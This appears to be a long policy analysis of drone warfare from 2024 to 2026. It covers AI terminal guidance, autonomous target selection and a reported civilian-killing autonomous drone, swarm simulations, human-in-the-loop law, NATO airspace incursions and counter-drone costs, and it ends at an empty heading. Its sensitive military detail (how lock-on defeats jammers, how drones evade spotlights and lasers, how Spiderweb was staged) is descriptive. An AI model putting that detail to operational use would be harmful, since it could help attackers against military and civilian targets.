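### What terminal guidance decides

Terminal guidance automates only the final approach to a target the operator has chosen. The operator launches the drone, flies it towards the enemy by live video, searches for a target, confirms by eye that it is worth hitting and marks it on the screen. Software then follows the marked object from one camera frame to the next and steers the drone towards it until impact. The operator can usually still make small corrections while the radio link holds.

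In this simple form, software only steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight. A human operator still decides whether to attack, where to search and which object to hit, and the software cannot distinguish a tank from an ambulance. It also aims poorly at weak spots. Ukrainian operators describe its accuracy as a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank but perhaps not where the armour is thin.

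A drone that can lock on to a target and finish the attack without its radio link can defeat a common type of jammer. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. These cut off the operator's video during the final approach, when flying by hand requires the most precision, but a drone that has locked on from farther away no longer needs the link. CSIS reports that the lock-on distance has grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in good conditions. Powerful long-range jammers can still break the link before the operator has found a target.

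A longer lock-on distance also means the operator decides to strike earlier. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover 1 kilometre and 72 seconds to cover 2. If the link fails after the lock, the operator cannot call off the strike, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

Automatic target recognition goes a step further, using software trained on pictures to search the video and point out objects that look like targets. The operator then approves or rejects each one. One Ukrainian product, ZIR, recognises infantry, artillery, tanks and other military vehicles, and also civilian cars and minivans, which soldiers on both sides drive. The software labels a vehicle by its shape and has no information about who is inside. Without the operator's approval, a drone running the same software would be an autonomous weapon.

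### How much it improves the hit rate

CSIS estimates that guidance over the last stretch of flight raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. These are the most useful public figures, but they come from interviews rather than counted flights. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study and once advised the Ukrainian government, interviewed Ukrainian officers, drone operators, and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The estimates may be biased, because the manufacturers sell the guidance modules and the units that received scarce equipment first were probably not average.

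If the higher figure counts only drones that locked on to a target, the success rate per launch is lower. For example, if jamming, weather and gunfire stop 40 percent of drones before the operator finds a target, and 75 percent of the rest hit, then 45 percent of all launches succeed.

The success rate without guidance is also uncertain. Watling and Reynolds's field notes imply that 20 to 40 percent of FPV drones succeed. Bondar's interviewees estimated 10 to 15 percent for most missions and 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled operators. Guidance might therefore multiply an ordinary pilot's success rate by five and double an expert's.

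At a 15 percent hit rate, a $350 drone costs about $2,330 per hit. A guided drone that hits 45 percent of the time is cheaper per hit as long as it costs less than $1,050, which leaves $700 for the extra equipment. For an expert who already hits 40 percent of the time without guidance, the same 45 percent would justify spending only about $44 more per drone. Terminal guidance is therefore worth most to armies with many average pilots, which includes every army that expands quickly.

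Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, out of nearly 2 million. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have it. If half the drones become three or four times as likely to hit and the other half stay the same, total hits rise 2 to 2.5 times, well short of the twelve-fold increase in killing power that Breaking Defense (2025) said the change would easily bring. Any larger increase would have to come from building more drones.

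Autonomy also shortens training. An FPV drone does not level itself as a Mavic does, so the pilot must control tilt, turn and power by hand, sometimes with a video delay of two or three seconds. According to CSIS, a soldier can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. The soldier must still reach the right area, recognise a camouflaged vehicle and know the local pattern of jamming. But the final dive used to be the hardest part to teach, and automating it lets an army replace lost pilots faster.

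### Faster Gerans that react

Russia has changed its long-range drones in several ways since 2024, and adding jet engines has had the greatest effect. The Geran-4 cruises at 350 to 500 kilometres an hour, about two to three times as fast as the propeller-driven Geran, according to RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*. The Geran-5 has a tube-shaped body like a cruise missile's and is about 150 kilometres an hour faster than the Geran-4. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence classes one version as a small cruise missile.

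Speed matters because interceptor drones usually attack from behind. An engineer at a defence contractor said his teams now have to approach the Geran-5 from the front, which is much harder (Rushton, 2026, *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones*). An interceptor flying at 400 kilometres an hour cannot catch a drone flying at 500 from behind. From the front, the two close at 900 kilometres an hour, or 250 metres a second, so an interceptor whose camera picks up the drone at 500 metres has two seconds to hit it.

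Ukraine's interception rate against jet-powered drones fell sharply and then recovered. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of the 2,730 jet-powered drones that Russia launched in September 2026, so more than 1,200 got through in one month. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that on 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 percent or more, and at 95 to 100 percent for propeller-driven drones. He called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation".

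His figures may describe the best recent weeks. If jets made up about half of November's launches, his figures imply an overall rate near 88 percent, while Owl Insight counted 82 percent for that month. The gap between the two kinds of drone is clear, though. Vivdych (2026), in *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*, reports that jets were 52 of the 77 drones launched on the night before 2 December, and that Ukraine again stopped a smaller share of them than of the others.

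The recovery has depended on scarce equipment. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters shoot down 40 percent of the jet drones and that Ukraine is short of air-to-air missiles for the F-16s. RUSI notes that constant interception has also used up the aircraft's flying life. Russia has created the same problem for Ukraine that American destroyers had in the Red Sea.

As a second change, many Gerans carry sensors that detect spotlights and the lasers that guide weapons. When a drone detects a beam, it performs a preset manoeuvre, usually a turn or a shallow dive to very low altitude. This works against two of the cheapest ways to shoot down a drone. Gun crews on pickup trucks use spotlights at night, and guided rockets such as APKWS need a laser spot on the target. The manoeuvre does not depend on where the shooter is, but a crew that loses its aim may not have time to find the drone again.

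Some Gerans also carry a forward camera and a radio link that other drones relay over long distances. An operator in Russia can steer the drone towards a moving target or try to ram an aircraft that is hunting it. Bronk concludes that NATO needs specialist crews to hunt drones from the air, preferably in two-seat aircraft so that one person can search at night with a thermal camera while the other flies. He doubts that flying instructors or reservists could keep up the skill part-time.

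Defenders can jam the video link that lets an operator steer a Russian Geran, a weakness the drone doesn't have when it flies a preset route. Only onboard targeting software lets it find targets in flight without depending on that link.

### When software picks the target

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone came down near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian military officials and specialists who examined the wreckage said the drone had no connection to its operator and had picked its own target. The New York Times reported their findings in August, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first documented civilian deaths from such a drone. A year earlier, Bondar had told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still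 call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine.

The physical evidence of what the drone could do is fairly strong. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer, a model that Nvidia does not sell in Russia but resellers offer (Ruberry 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The object-recognition software was unencrypted and still readable (Katola 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). The evidence of what happened that day is weaker. The drone hit a wall before it reached the petrol station (Tu.no 2026, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*), and the code can establish which objects the software was looking for but not why the drone flew where it did. All the investigators worked for or with one side in the war, though they had also examined wrecks from several other attacks.

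Five months later, on 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and damaging the opera house and the German embassy in the city centre. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky on military technology, said that one set of jammers over the capital blocks satellite navigation and another blocks radio control. The drones therefore fell back on their own targeting software and hit "anywhere", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026).

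If Beskrestnov is right, jamming over a city no longer stops a drone but can still change which building it hits. Russia had already been sending jet drones at schools, clinics and shopping centres, so nobody can say whether the jamming led to more deaths or fewer. Beskrestnov's explanation is also not the only one. Another analyst whom Kryzhanivska quotes believes that Russia sent about 60 to 65 jet drones at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours to test and adjust its optical guidance, using videos that residents posted to see where the drones landed. Attacks meant only to terrorise residents would look much the same from the ground.

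### Swarms and salvos

News reports often call any large drone attack a swarm. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, define swarms more narrowly, as groups of autonomous vehicles that coordinate to achieve goals. When a defender shoots down one drone in a swarm, the others change what they do, for example by taking over its target or closing the gap in a search. In a Russian salvo of 500 Gerans and decoys, planners fix the routes and timing beforehand, and most drones keep to the plan when others are shot down. Such a salvo can overwhelm a defence by numbers alone, but a swarm could do so with fewer drones because it would not send more to a target that one has already destroyed.

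Fielded swarms have been small. CSIS found only small-scale experiments in early 2025. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian troops had used software from a local company, Swarmer, in more than 100 operations, typically with one scout drone and two bombers that coordinated the timing of their strikes among themselves. A person still approved the attack. Coordinating dozens of drones is much harder because they need a link to one another, which defenders can also jam.

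The evidence for larger swarms comes from simulation. Clark and colleagues, most of them at the US Naval Postgraduate School, simulated three kinds of mission. In the first, a defending swarm flew out to meet a swarm heading for a valuable target, and the researchers varied the number of drones on each side and the range and rate of fire of their weapons. In the second, drones with and without the ability to share data searched an area while some of them were lost. In the third, pursuers chased targets that scattered in random directions.

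They then used a standard technique from physics to look for a simple formula behind the results. The technique relies on the fact that units of measurement cannot affect who wins, so range and rate of fire matter only as ratios between the two sides. In the battle between swarms, the outcome depended on a single quantity, an "effective swarm size" that combined the numbers of drones with those ratios. The swarm failed below sharp break points in this quantity and succeeded above them.

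For a defender, this would mean that adding interceptors could help very little until their number neared the threshold, and then help a great deal. A base with half the interceptors it needs might be hardly safer than one with none. The researchers could not predict where the thresholds would be, and they warn that nobody has yet checked the underlying model against real drones.

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) tests whether a trained program can choose targets better than a hand-written rule. In the simulation, 50 drones of varying speed, size and explosive power fly at three protected zones, defended by four guns that can each target one drone at a time. Palmas trained the program over 80 million simulated steps, penalising it according to the explosive power of each drone that got through and the value of what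 it hit. Over hundreds of attacks, the program allowed less damage on average than the rule, but the four guns still could not stop every drone.

The attackers in this study are a salvo by the narrow definition, because each follows a fixed path and none reacts to the guns. They also start within about 100 metres of the gun line, so the simulation resembles the last seconds of a raid more than the defence of a city. A program trained on these predictable drones might lose its advantage against drones that adapt.

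### Who decides to strike

Three terms describe the human role. With a human in the loop, software may find and track targets, but a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. If the investigators are right, the Zaporizhzhia drone operated with a human out of the loop. An FPV drone with terminal guidance has a human in the loop until the operator marks the target, but if the link fails, the human is out of the loop for the last kilometre.

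American policy does not require a human in the loop. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further human intervention. It allows such weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new ones before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt from these reviews, so a gun that fires on incoming drones by itself while a crew watches could qualify.

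In Ukraine, a person decides whether to strike, but this is more a matter of practice than law. According to CSIS, the country had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon in early 2025. Commanders told Bondar they wanted humans only to approve attacks, with as much autonomy as possible in everything else, from reconnaissance to the final approach. The practice could change quickly because some drones already carry the software that would replace human approval.

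No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force when a drone hit Zaporizhzhia, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding one by 2026. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. A group of experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, and its mandate runs to a review conference due in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a text. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against.

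*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) cites the drone war as an example of competition overriding governance. It argues that each side does better by building more drones whatever the other does, although both might prefer mutual restraint. Its evidence is mostly the growth in drone production, but the argument fits autonomy better, because the UN talks never sought to limit how many drones a state builds.

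Jamming is the first military reason to remove the human, because without a dependable link a long-range drone can hit only places whose coordinates its crew already knew. A drone that searches an area by itself can attack trucks, launchers and trains that have moved, and it needs neither a satellite network nor a chain of relays. It also needs no pilot, which is especially important to Ukraine because Russia has more soldiers. Software does not tire, and it avoids the video delay that makes fast vehicles hard to hit. The Molfar study adds that attackers can tolerate software that is wrong even a quarter of the time, because the drones are cheap enough to send in large numbers.

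That last point is also the main objection. A quarter of 1,000 drones is 250, and each could hit someone. A shell that misses usually lands in a field near its target, whereas a drone that misidentifies its target accurately hits the wrong thing. The laws of war require attackers to tell soldiers from civilians, and software that recognises minivans cannot do that. If a drone kills civilians, it is unclear whether the officer who chose the area, the engineer who trained the software or the government that bought it should be held responsible.

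Soldiers have their own reasons to hesitate. Both armies drive Soviet-designed vehicles, so software trained to find Russian T-72s would also attack Ukrainian ones, such as Bohdanov's. Opponents can also paint, cover and imitate vehicles, so Ukrainian engineers have to keep retraining their software on new footage. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported in September that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

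Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee meaningful human control. The Molfar study cites work by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on software that proposes targets to a human. People tend to trust such proposals more than their own judgment, and faster proposals leave less time to check each one, so an operator may press the button without having decided anything. A separate UN study found that control depends on the operator's training, the screen design, the time available and a way to cancel. An FPV operator who has worked for ten hours and has a few seconds before the link fails meets the formal requirement, but exercises much less judgment than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

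## 2024 to 2026: drones over home territory

From December 2023 onwards, unidentified or hostile drones appeared over American bases and over NATO members from Norway to Bulgaria. Some were certainly Russian, and others were Ukrainian drones that had strayed. Nobody has publicly identified the rest. An officer defending home territory has to decide whether to shoot a drone down, often without knowing who sent it, without a suitable weapon, or without the legal right to fire.

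| Date | Place | What flew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Langley, Virginia | Unidentified drones, over 17 days | No shots |
| 9–10 September 2025 | Poland | About 20 Russian drones | Jets shot down four |
| 22–28 September 2025 | Denmark and Norway | Unidentified drones | Airports closed |
| 19 May 2026 | Estonia | One drone, probably Ukrainian | An F-16 shot it down |
| 29 May 2026 | Galați, Romania | A Russian Geran-2 | No shots; it hit a block of flats |
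| 14 August 2026 | Latvia | One Ukrainian drone | A Eurofighter shot it down |
| 17 October 2026 | Romanian waters | Two Russian jet-powered Gerans | F-16s shot down both |
| 1 November 2026 | Latvia | One drone, probably a Russian Geran | An interceptor drone took off, but the target left |
| 11 November 2026 | Latvia | Three drones of unstated origin | Jets followed one but did not shoot it down |

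### Langley and the unexplained flights

In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of the drones over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, which houses F-22 fighters. General Mark Kelly, then head of the Air Force's combat command, watched some of them. He estimated that the first was about 20 feet long and flying at more than 100 miles an hour, at 3,000 to 4,000 feet. Others followed it. Officials considered jamming the drones but feared this would disrupt emergency calls and Wi-Fi in the surrounding towns. Lasers and other directed-energy weapons could have endangered airliners. The Air Force moved some of the F-22s to another base and has never publicly said who flew the drones.

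Langley is better documented than most cases because the Air Force confirmed the flights and a senior officer saw them. Many reported sightings turn out to be harmless. In late 2024 the FBI received more than 5,000 reports of drones over New Jersey and nearby states and found about 100 worth pursuing. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. General Gregory Guillot, the head of US Northern Command, told senators in February 2025 that the military had detected about 350 drones over some 100 American installations in 2024, a count that does not distinguish spies from careless hobbyists.

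Europe had a similar episode. *Drones over Denmark* (Szymański, 2025) describes a week of sightings that shut airports in Copenhagen, Billund, Aalborg and Oslo, some of them for hours. Witnesses also reported drones over Skrydstrup, Denmark's main fighter base. The sightings clustered over important infrastructure in Jutland, which suggests a purpose, but guards watching the sky more closely at such places could also produce a cluster.

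### Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones launched from inside Russia. Its security service, the SBU, said it had spent about 18 months preparing Operation Spiderweb and had smuggled in 117 FPV drones. Workers hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins on lorries, and drivers who reportedly knew nothing about the cargo parked near the bases. The roofs opened by remote control, and operators steered the drones through Russia's mobile-phone network. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

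The SBU, Ukraine's security service, claimed to have hit 41 Russian aircraft worth $7 billion. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10, and satellite images showed wrecked bombers at two bases. Russia no longer builds the types of bomber it lost. On the American estimate, Ukraine used about 12 drones for each aircraft it destroyed. Even at $5,000 each, the Pentagon's starting price for a cheap attack drone, all 117 drones would have cost less than $600,000. The harder part was the year and a half of secret work, which few armed groups could match.

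Russia's defence ministry said it had repelled the attacks at three bases and admitted that aircraft had caught fire at the other two. One video shows passers-by throwing stones at drones leaving a lorry. Border radars had nothing to detect, and a drone launched from a lorry 5 kilometres away arrives in three minutes at 100 kilometres an hour.

Western air forces are exposed in the same way. American B-52 bombers, for example, are also parked in the open. A similar attack on a Western base would start outside the fence, where the base commander has the least authority, and jamming the mobile network to stop the drones would cut off everyone living nearby. Shelters and nets avoid both problems, which strengthens the case for passive defence that General Gainey made in 2021.

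### Poland, September 2025

The largest incursion into NATO airspace came three months later. Between 19 and 21 Russian drones entered Poland overnight, and some flew halfway across the country, according to IntelliNews' *Eastern flank drone incidents test Nato's defences* (2026). New Eastern Europe (2025) reports that Warsaw's airports closed and that Poland invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, under which allies consult about a threat. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down four of the drones, the first time allied jets had destroyed Russian drones over NATO territory.

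Shooting down four of about 20 drones would be a poor result in Ukraine, but Polish commanders said their pilots had fired only at drones they considered dangerous. Most of the wrecks were Gerberas, cheap foam and plywood aircraft that Russia often uses as decoys, and prosecutors found no explosives in them. The worst damage on the ground was to a house in the village of Wyryki, and nobody was hurt. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had hit the house after the missile's guidance failed, and a government minister said this was likely.

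*Russian Drone Incursions in Poland and Romania* (Starinac and Bostenaru, 2025) reports that Russia and Belarus denied the incursion was intentional. Ukrainian jamming may have diverted some of the drones, but it seems unlikely to have sent about 20 into Poland in one night. *Russia UAV campaign over Europe* lists several ways Moscow could benefit from such flights, including learning how quickly allies respond and making small violations seem normal. NATO responded with Eastern Sentry, an operation that moved more fighters and other existing equipment to its eastern flank.

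### Romania

Romania has had by far the most confirmed Russian drones of any NATO country, because Russia bombs Ukrainian ports just across the Danube. *Więcej chęci niż środków. Rumunia wobec zagrożenia dronowego* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, gives the 2025 figures. Pricop (2026), in *Defence Ministry*, gives the Romanian ministry's totals up to 19 October 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 19 October | Since February 2022 |
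|---|---|---|---|
| Russian attacks near the border | 28 | 97 | 164 |
| Unauthorised incursions | 9 | 35 | 54 |
| Incursions per attack | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Drones shot down | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Incursions into Romania rose almost fourfold between 2025 and October 2026, but attacks on the ports rose about three and a half times, so the ratio between them has hardly changed. If Russia had begun a separate campaign of deliberate flights into Romania, the ratio should have risen sharply. The figures suggest that most incursions are spillover from the bombing of the ports. Russia is still responsible for them, because it keeps attacking targets so close to the border knowing that about one attack in three will send a drone into Romania.

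Other counts are higher. Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* reports more than 40 incursions in the first half of 2026, a figure that may include fragments found on the ground. *Romania reports 422 drone alerts in 2026 in major escalation* (2026) gives the interior minister's count of 466 drone alerts since the war began, 422 of them in 2026, though an alert can sound without a drone crossing the border.

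For years, Romania sent up jets when drones entered its airspace but did not fire. JURIST's *Romania dispatch* (2026) reports that in November 2025 a drone flew deeper into the country than any before it, and neither the Romanian F-16s nor the German Eurofighters that took off brought it down. On 29 May 2026, a Geran-2 hit a block of flats in the Danube city of Galați, starting a fire and injuring two people. The authorities said they had too little time to intercept it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Wake-Up Call on the Danube*. Romania closed the Russian consulate in Constanța and called an emergency session of the UN Security Council. Review of Democracy's *Romania’s Deterrence Problem Is Bigger Than One Drone* (2026) welcomed these steps but argued that Moscow had little to fear from crossing the border as long as Romania never fired.

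Romania first shot down a drone on 24 July, when an F-16 hit a Shahed-type, and it destroyed two more in the next two days. The fourth, shot down on 16 August, was a Geran-2 that came in from Moldova (Romania Insider, *Romania shoots down fourth Russian drone on national territory*, 2026). On 17 October two F-16s shot down two drones over Romanian waters in the Black Sea. The defence minister said the drones were flying at 450 kilometres an hour and were probably jet-powered Geran-4s. One spent about two minutes in Romanian airspace and the other about five (Greet, *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Russian Drones Inside Romanian Airspace*, 2026). At least one pilot used a Sidewinder missile.

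Pilots typically get only about two minutes. Territorial waters extend 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres), and a Geran-4 crosses them in three minutes. In this case the pilots succeeded because radar had detected the drones far out over the open sea and the jets were already in the air. Near Galați the border is much closer to the targets. On 20 August Romanian radar detected an aircraft 58 minutes before it entered the country, but it crashed three minutes after crossing, so a pilot allowed to fire only over Romania had just those three minutes. The German Marshall Fund therefore asks whether allies should shoot down drones over Ukraine at Kyiv's request, which would give pilots more time but bring NATO closer to the war.

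Shooting has not visibly deterred Russia. OSW had counted 30 incursions for the year by 27 September, and the ministry had counted 35 three weeks later, which implies about twice the earlier weekly rate. The numbers are small, but they fit the view that the incursions follow the bombing.

### Strays over the Baltic states

Many of the drones that have entered Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were Ukrainian. Ukraine attacks Russian oil ports on the Baltic with long-range drones, and Russian jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation push some of them off course. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) reports nine incidents in 2025 and at least 15 in 2026 by 21 May.

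Stray drones can do serious harm. In May 2026 drones crashed in eastern Latvia, and the Latvian National Armed Forces found debris at an oil depot in Rēzekne where four empty tanks had been damaged. The resulting political row brought down the government. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO duty shot down a drone over southern Estonia, the first time this had happened there. Ukraine apologised for the drone, and Russia threatened retaliation if Ukraine launched any from Baltic territory, according to the Associated Press' *NATO jet shoots down what’s believed to be a Ukrainian drone over*. The next day Lithuania told people in Vilnius to take shelter because of a drone near the Belarusian border.

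UK Defence Journal's *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia near Russia* reports that NATO sent two Italian Eurofighters and two Turkish F-16s against a single drone over Latvia on 14 August, and that one of the Eurofighters destroyed it. Six days later, the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality was a Ukrainian unmanned aerial* (2026) confirmed that the drone was Ukrainian. Governments have to decide whether to fire long before they know whose drone it is. Shooting down a stray Ukrainian drone is defensible, since its warhead is just as dangerous to the people below, but treating one as a Russian attack could be a disastrous mistake.

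By November Latvia was using interceptor drones to identify intruders as well as to attack them. On 1 November, according to nra.lv's *NBS atklāj, kādu valstu droni "viesojās" Latvijā* (2026), an interceptor followed a drone that crossed back into Russia 19 minutes after the alert. The interceptor's crew then triggered its self-destruct mechanism, and residents heard the explosion. After studying the interceptor's data and consulting Ukrainian colleagues, Latvian specialists concluded that the intruder was most likely a Geran, but they could not tell whether it carried explosives. The next night, images from another interceptor showed a drone that looked Ukrainian.

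These units cover only the eastern border. On 11 November a drone entered from Lithuania instead, crossed Latvia from south to north and flew on towards Estonia, where sensors lost it. NATO jets had followed it from Lithuania. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Naktī uz 11. novembri Latvijas gaisa telpā ielidojuši trīs bezpilota lidaparāti* explains that conditions were never right to shoot it down, partly because of the risk to civilians. Another unidentified drone crossed the border briefly on 27 November, according to Reuters' *Drone briefly violates Latvian airspace, Latvian armed forces say* (2026).

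### Why peacetime defence is harder

Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in February 2022, so its gun crews can assume that a slow, unidentified aircraft at night is military. NATO countries have airliners, air ambulances, police helicopters and thousands of lawful drones in the air. American crews in Syria and Iraq judged an object by its course, height and speed, but this works much less well when civilian aircraft share the airspace. Closing the airspace removes the confusion but gives whoever sent the drone an easy success, as in Warsaw and Copenhagen.

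Bullets and missiles that miss fall to the ground, and a drone hit over a town may still explode when it lands. The Congressional Budget Office notes that policy may limit how far out an American base can use even interceptor drones, which carry no warhead, because debris could fall on civilians. A laser that misses could blind someone or damage a satellite. Waiting until the drone is over fields or the sea is safer, but a drone that is inside the country for only three minutes may never reach either.

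Jamming can cut off bystanders' phones, and interference with satellite navigation affects airliners. The Ukrainian drones entered Latvia because Russia had jammed them, and a NATO country that jammed a drone over its own territory could likewise send it into another town or across another border.

Governments at peace also tolerate failure less. Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis told the Kyiv Independent that even one death can have an outsized effect, so governments choose the most reliable weapon even when it costs far more. This helps explain why jets made all the shoot-downs in the table above. Their missiles cost $400,000 each according to the paper, and $762,000 according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. Justin Bronk says sending fighters after single drones is simpler than finding the people and supplies to run thousands of cheap short-range systems along a border.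 He would give the fighters cheaper rockets, and RUSI has proposed a shared NATO squadron for the job.

Allies have also feared escalation. Iulian Chifu, a Romanian security analyst, says that many governments worried Russia would treat them as parties to the war if they fired on drones. After the drone incidents in Galați and Rēzekne, letting a drone through began to look like the greater political risk.

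### Who may shoot

In May 2025 Romania adopted a law that lets its military shoot down drones and aircraft that violate its airspace in peacetime. Lithuania passed a similar law that September. The Romanian power applies across the whole country and depends on the aircraft having entered without permission.

American law depends mainly on what lies underneath the drone. Section 130i of title 10 of the US Code allows the defence secretary to authorise troops and civilian employees to act against drones that threaten a "covered" facility or asset. To qualify, a site must be in the United States or its territories, and the secretary must have identified it through a risk assessment in consultation with the transportation secretary. It must also relate directly to one of nine missions:

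- nuclear deterrence
- missile defence
- national security space
- protection of the presidential line of succession
- air defence of the United States
- combat support agencies
- special operations
- making, storing, moving or dismantling high-explosive munitions
- major test ranges

Every installation, covered or not, can defend itself against a hostile act or clear hostile intent, so a commander could fire at a drone diving on a hangar. The case is much less clear for a drone that only hovers and films, as those at Langley may have done.

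In January 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general published *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Inspectors visited 10 sites where drones had intruded and interviewed officials from 31 Pentagon organisations. They found more than 20 policies, memos, orders and checklists on using counter-drone equipment at home, some of which contradicted one another.

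The Pentagon struggled to decide which sites the law covered. Its policy did not explain how training, or military work at places the Pentagon does not run, could fit the nine missions. It had drawn up a list of covered sites in 2018, but by May 2025 its policy office and the services were keeping conflicting lists. Covered sites could still have trouble using counter-drone equipment. Navy officials said the guards at their shipbuilding office in Newport News, near Langley, were contractors, whom section 130i does not allow to operate it. A Chinese student had used a drone to photograph the shipyard there in January 2024.

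The other problem was that a 2020 memo required a covered site to buy and install its equipment, test it in working conditions, and consult the aviation and communications regulators before applying for permission to use it. Each service had its own set of application forms and its own chain of approvals. Some officials did not apply because they believed the law did not allow the equipment they wanted. The inspectors concluded that a large percentage of installations had no approval to use counter-drone equipment, though the public version of their advisory gives no number.

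Buying equipment before getting permission to use it was expensive. If a base bought the fullest defence in the Congressional Budget Office's study and then waited a year for permission, it would lose $15 million to $19 million worth of the equipment's useful life. Buying a smaller set to test would waste less, but the base would still spend money without knowing whether it could ever switch the system on.

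The inspectors recommended a single policy setting out who is responsible for what, which sites qualify and how to apply. The Army secretary agreed on the Pentagon's behalf. The new counter-drone task force then worked with the policy office to clarify the guidance for base commanders, and the inspector general closed the recommendation on 24 February 2026, five weeks after publishing it. The War Department's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery of Counter-UAS* reports this as a success. The task force also published a guide to physical protection and helped local police apply for $250 million in federal grants before the football World Cup.

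Closing the recommendation means the Pentagon documented the changes it had promised. The task force's account does not give the number of bases approved since. It reports just over $30 million of rapid purchases in six months, less than half the price of the most complete defence for one base. Romania's experience suggests that clearer rules may have limited effect. Its military had legal authority to fire for 14 months before it first did so, and Galați was hit in the meantime.

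### What it costs to defend one base

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the fullest defence it considered would cost $74 million to buy and install, plus $5 million a year for support. The equipment would need replacing every four to five years because drones change quickly.

annual cost = purchase price ÷ service life + annual support

One base costs about $19.8 million a year if the systems last five years ($74 million ÷ 5 + $5 million), or $23.5 million if they last four ($74 million ÷ 4 + $5 million). For 100 bases, the annual cost is roughly $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion. The office assumes no bulk discount, partly because many firms already compete to sell these systems.

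Cheaper options include sixteen handheld jammers, which cost about $1 million and protect the base's own 25 square miles, and twelve fixed systems that detect and jam radio links, which cost about $13 million and protect 100 square miles. Either might stop a hobbyist's drone or a simple spy drone, but neither would work against a drone that uses no radio link. Most of the extra $61 million for the fullest defence goes on radars, interceptors, their installation and the software that connects them.

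The estimate leaves out several costs, the largest of which is staffing, because the office assumes that the services would use troops they already have. If the Army added a company of 66 soldiers to run the equipment around the clock, each base would cost another $6.6 million a year, raising the total to between $26 million and $30 million. For 100 bases, that means 6,600 soldiers and up to $3 billion a year. The Pentagon also spends more than $300 million a year on counter-drone research, which the office counts separately. The support figure covers spare parts, engineering, inspections and software, but not replacements for interceptors fired in an attack.

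The study also assumes ideal conditions, so hills, woods or an awkwardly shaped base would raise the price. It does not cover units on the move, drones as large as a Shahed, or the legal questions that the inspectors found troublesome.

Whether the money is well spent depends on what the base holds. The Air Force puts the cost of an F-22 at $143 million, so even counting the extra soldiers, the defence would pay for itself if it saved one of these fighters every five years or so. After Spiderweb, the spending is easy to justify at Langley, but it would be much harder to justify at a supply depot.

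## Early 2026: the Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Arab states around the Persian Gulf that host them. The following weeks were the largest test so far of American-built defences against cheap drones. According to Rose's *Air and Missile Defense in the Gulf*, the Gulf states had been buying Patriot missiles since the mid-1990s. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also owned THAAD, an American system that destroys ballistic missiles at high altitude. Some of the Gulf states' shorter-range weapons came from France, Russia and China. Commanders in the war were free to fire, unlike the officers at Langley, so the war mainly tested detection, cost and numbers.

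### How many drones

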